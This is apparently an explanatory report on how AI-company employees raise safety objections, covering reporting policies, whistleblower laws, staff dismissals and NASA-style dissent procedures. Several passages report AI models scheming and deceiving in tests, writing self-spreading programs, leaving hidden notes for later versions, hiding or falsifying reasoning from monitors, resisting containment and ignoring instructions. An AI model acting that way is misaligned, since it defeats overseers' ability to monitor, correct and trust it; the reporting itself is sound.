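An employee who thinks a system is unsafe can tell a manager, a safety committee, an anonymous reporting line, the board, a regulator or the press, or can resign in protest. Shane Jones tried several of these routes at Microsoft, while the two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring emailed executives directly. Most people who receive such warnings have no deadline for responding, and few can stop a release.

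### What three AI developers promise their staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of AI policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for an AI safety concern, such as a gap in the launch process or a new risk from a model's abilities. It encourages staff to discuss these concerns with colleagues first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the compliance team, anonymously if they wish. Compliance consults specialists and may pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (which advises executives on dangerous capabilities) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

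OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That helps if a warning was lost or nobody understood it. But if the right executive understood the warning and rejected it, compliance can conclude that the process worked. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, found no way for an objector to appeal.

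AIWI nevertheless rated the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. The improvements it praised include the new deadlines, although these apply only to misconduct.

Anthropic's staff can raise concerns through three main channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Reports made on the anonymous line go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the person reporting doesn't trust that officer. AIWI points out that the published rules for this line cover only breaches of the policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies.

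How useful the anonymous line is therefore depends on how much the framework binds the company. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the targets in the company's safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments". It also says the company cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if competitors do not. An employee who thinks Anthropic has missed a target or not followed a recommendation may therefore have no breach to report, even with a good argument about safety.

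According to AIWI, Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy by January 2026. The company's Frontier Safety Framework lets its governance bodies decide whether to release models with dangerous capabilities, but doesn't explain how an employee can object.

The table combines the companies' policies with the legal duties described below.

| Route | Who has to answer | By when | Power to stop a release |
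|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The manager, who at OpenAI must pass concerns on promptly | No fixed date | Rarely |
| Safety committee | At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, if compliance refers the concern | No published date | The board's committee can delay a release, but the advisory group can only recommend it |
| Anonymous line | OpenAI's compliance team, or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | California requires monthly updates on qualifying reports | Not through the line itself |
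| Board | Directors receive reports but need not answer each objector | California requires quarterly briefings | Yes |
| Regulator | The authority that receives the report | EU national authorities normally acknowledge it within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months | The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market, while California can seek fines |
| Press | Nobody | No date | None |
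| Resignation | Nobody | No date | None |

Formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors. Fortune (2025) lists this among the conflicts at OpenAI that appeared to stem from disagreements over safety, though the board did not give safety as its reason.

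Staff may also be afraid to use the channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. It also cites research that found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but not that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people raise concerns at work first.

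### Resignations, a petition and three dismissals

An objector who resigns can speak more freely but loses any say in later decisions. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

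Staff also act together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to regulate the speed of AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The letter is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it did not ask any company to stop a particular project, and management had little reason to resist it.

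OpenAI reacted differently when three of its safety researchers spoke to an outside evaluator. By 1 October 2026 it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the evaluator to disappear. All three had argued inside the company against designs that could make models more capable but harder to monitor.

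OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers say the company never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, one of the three, said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

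Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared. But OpenAI's written policy has a gap that could affect other people. It protects reports to government authorities and to Congress, but METR is neither. The same policy lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. A researcher who consults an independent evaluator about a safety problem may therefore violate the policy and have no protection under it.

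### Formal dissent at NASA, the nuclear regulator and Boeing

After the Columbia accident, NASA created a procedure for *formal dissent*. The objector and the decision-maker jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send this to the next level of management. That manager must record a decision, and the objector can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Under such a procedure, the objection at the Challenger teleconference could have gone above the managers who dismissed it.

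NASA also gave some engineers and safety officers the role of *technical authority*. They are funded separately from the programme they check, and the programme's manager needs their agreement to relax a technical requirement or accept a risk to people's safety. If they refuse, the manager has to take the dispute to someone more senior.

In June 2006, NASA was preparing to launch the Shuttle Discovery, although foam could still break off from some parts of the external tank. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, recommended waiting for a redesign. Michael Griffin, the agency's head, overruled them. He argued that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had a refuge and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned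 safely.

NASA's procedure worked in that the person with authority heard the objection and answered it openly. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, because if the chance of losing the Shuttle had been one in 50, it would still have landed safely 49 times out of 50.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a *differing professional opinion* against an official position. A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the objector can appeal. In July 2013, Michael Peck, the agency's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. Peck got a reasoned answer, but the plant kept running for the roughly ten months before the first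 decision. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex within six months of each other, so a review that slow could end after the company had replaced the model.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to protect people in aviation who raise safety objections. Boeing employees do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, so their employer can put pressure on them. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 introduced penalties for managers who interfere with this work and extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. It also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation at Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish people through pay and furlough decisions. It also found a disconnect between senior managers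 and other employees over safety.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Until 2024, many people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. Vox reported the terms that May, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and dropped the terms. OpenAI says it had opened its anonymous line only a month earlier.

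In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk, according to TechRepublic. They also asked for protection if they went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)).

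Later laws met only some of these demands.

| Law | Whom staff can tell | What the disclosure must concern |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No whistleblower protection of its own, but general state law covers reports to supervisors and public bodies | Under the general law, a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
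| The EU's whistleblower directive and AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The employer, regulators or Congress | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law involving AI, or failures to respond to serious AI dangers |

SB 53 is the most specific of these laws, but its protection for AI whistleblowers is narrow. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as an attack with AI-designed weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An engineer who warned that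 a chatbot was worsening individual users' delusions would probably have to rely on a different law for protection.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates and brief directors at least quarterly. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though the company may provide both in practice. AIWI praised OpenAI for not limiting its anonymous line to the employees SB 53 covers.

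Disclosures to journalists get the least protection. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU staff, going public may be protected if an authority failed to act within the legal time limit, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if an official report would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for disclosures to the press. The main US financial laws don't provide it either, because the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more internal reports, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026.

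### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge user

Some internal warnings are about a particular user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated checks flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, the Wall Street Journal reported the following February. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then died by suicide.

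OpenAI said it referred users to the police only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met the threshold. It also argued that too many referrals could invade people's privacy and distress young users and their families. If the Journal's report is right, OpenAI heard the employees who wanted a referral and overruled them.

After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police information about the user. Later that month, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, it said it had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before it would act. It said it would have referred the account it had banned under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. OpenAI had discovered that this user had opened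 a second account, so the ban had been only a partial fix.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew of the user's mental health problems, and had removed guns from the family home and later returned them. A looser threshold would also report more people who would not go on to attack anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI flags 10,000 users a year for violent writing and five of them will go on to attack someone. If the new rule refers 1,000 users, including four of the five, the police receive 250 reports for every attacker, and 996 of the people reported would not have attacked anyone. That may still be worthwhile if officers can check the reports quickly and carefully.

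### Warnings that changed a release

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. In the tests, the model schemed and deceived at high rates. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its own safety report that May. It said it had since fixed a fault in the early version, and it released a later version after more training.

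Anthropic did not release the version Apollo warned about, but developers normally replace early versions. Apollo's warning may therefore have changed the training more than the release date.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to release that model. It considered the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a cheaper model. Infobae reported that on 18 November the company said it was holding back models when it needed more time and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI has attributed the decision to test results, not to a particular objector, so the case is better evidence that it acts on tests than that it listens to dissent.

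The clearest human objection was to a sexual-content mode for ChatGPT. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing opposed the plan, and that one feared the chatbot could become a "sexy suicide coach" for emotionally dependent users. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's system for estimating age had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI postponed the launch, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely.

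Besides the advisers, doubts among some staff and investors influenced the decision, as did OpenAI's move to drop side projects and concentrate on its main products. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed the mode, but said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

In all three cases the company had not yet released the product and had something else to sell in the meantime. That made delay easier than it was for the FAA, which would have had to ground aircraft already carrying passengers. Three cases are too few to show that timing matters more than the quality of the argument, but they suggest that objections are most likely to change the decision if they are raised before the launch date becomes hard to move.

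### Robinson's essay and the concerns of November 2026

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes. He criticised a safety culture built on "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to draw on expertise from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to develop new science for ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

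Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson's examples included the Hugging Face attack and the automatic stop that failed in September. He argued that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineers or the aviation industry. He also wrote that he should have stayed to fight for change, but the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

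OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. But Robinson complains that OpenAI waits for a problem before it acts, and pausing after an incident doesn't address that. Aviation and spaceflight also learned most of their safety lessons after people had died, which is a good reason for AI developers to borrow their procedures now.

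A larger group spoke anonymously soon afterwards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

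Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that leaders would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model kept inside the company can still be unsafe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if it lost money. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time to improve security.

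Anthropic's point is a strong objection to the proposal to keep powerful models for internal use, since the model that led the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. But it isn't an argument against the employees who want training to stop. Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Their fear about profits is about future decisions, so it isn't evidence that anyone has overruled them yet.

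Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public should hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Speaking to Congress could be safer for them than speaking to reporters, because OpenAI's policy explicitly lets staff report concerns to Congress without telling the company first.

### The warnings nobody counts

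People usually hear about a warning after something has gone wrong. Investigators search the files, find the memo and ask why nobody acted on it. They rarely search the files of a product that worked, so mistaken warnings usually go unnoticed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event ended also overestimate how predictable it was.

In this invented example, two companies each receive 1,000 internal warnings. At each company, 50 are well founded, meaning that a serious failure will follow if managers ignore them. Company A's managers cannot tell which warnings are well founded, so they act on 40% of the well-founded warnings and 40% of the rest. Company B's managers judge better, acting on 80% of the well-founded warnings and 20% of the rest.

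| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded warnings heeded | 20 | 40 |
| Unfounded warnings heeded | 380 | 190 |
| Well-founded warnings overruled, each followed by a failure | 30 | 10 |
| Unfounded warnings overruled | 570 | 760 |
| Share of overruled warnings that were well founded | 5% | 1.3% |

An investigator who starts from the failures that occurred at the two companies finds that managers had overruled a warning before each one. Managers at both companies therefore seem equally unwilling to listen, although Company B had a third as many failures and caused half as many needless delays. The investigator also misses the 60 failures that managers at the two companies prevented.

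Managers at Company A could truthfully say that 95% of the warnings they overruled came to nothing. That still wouldn't justify overruling them. If $p$ is the chance that a warning is well founded, $L$ is the loss from the failure and $C$ is the cost of acting on the warning, then acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pL > C$$

If $p$ is 5%, managers should act whenever the failure would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. Waiting for warmer weather before launching Challenger would have been far less than a twentieth as bad as losing the crew and the Shuttle. A demand to withdraw a widely used chatbot for a year is harder to judge, because withdrawing it would also cause large losses.

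The cases in which companies heeded a warning don't fill in the table either, because nobody knows how many people ChatGPT's sexual-content mode would have harmed, or what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use. Scolese and O'Connor's objection at NASA is one of the few well-documented warnings that a leader overruled without a disaster, and it is public partly because NASA required a record.

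AI companies could collect the missing numbers by recording every serious objection when someone raises it, along with what that person expects to happen and by when, and later checking every prediction. The staff who spoke to Mills would be good people to start with, because nobody yet knows whether they are right.
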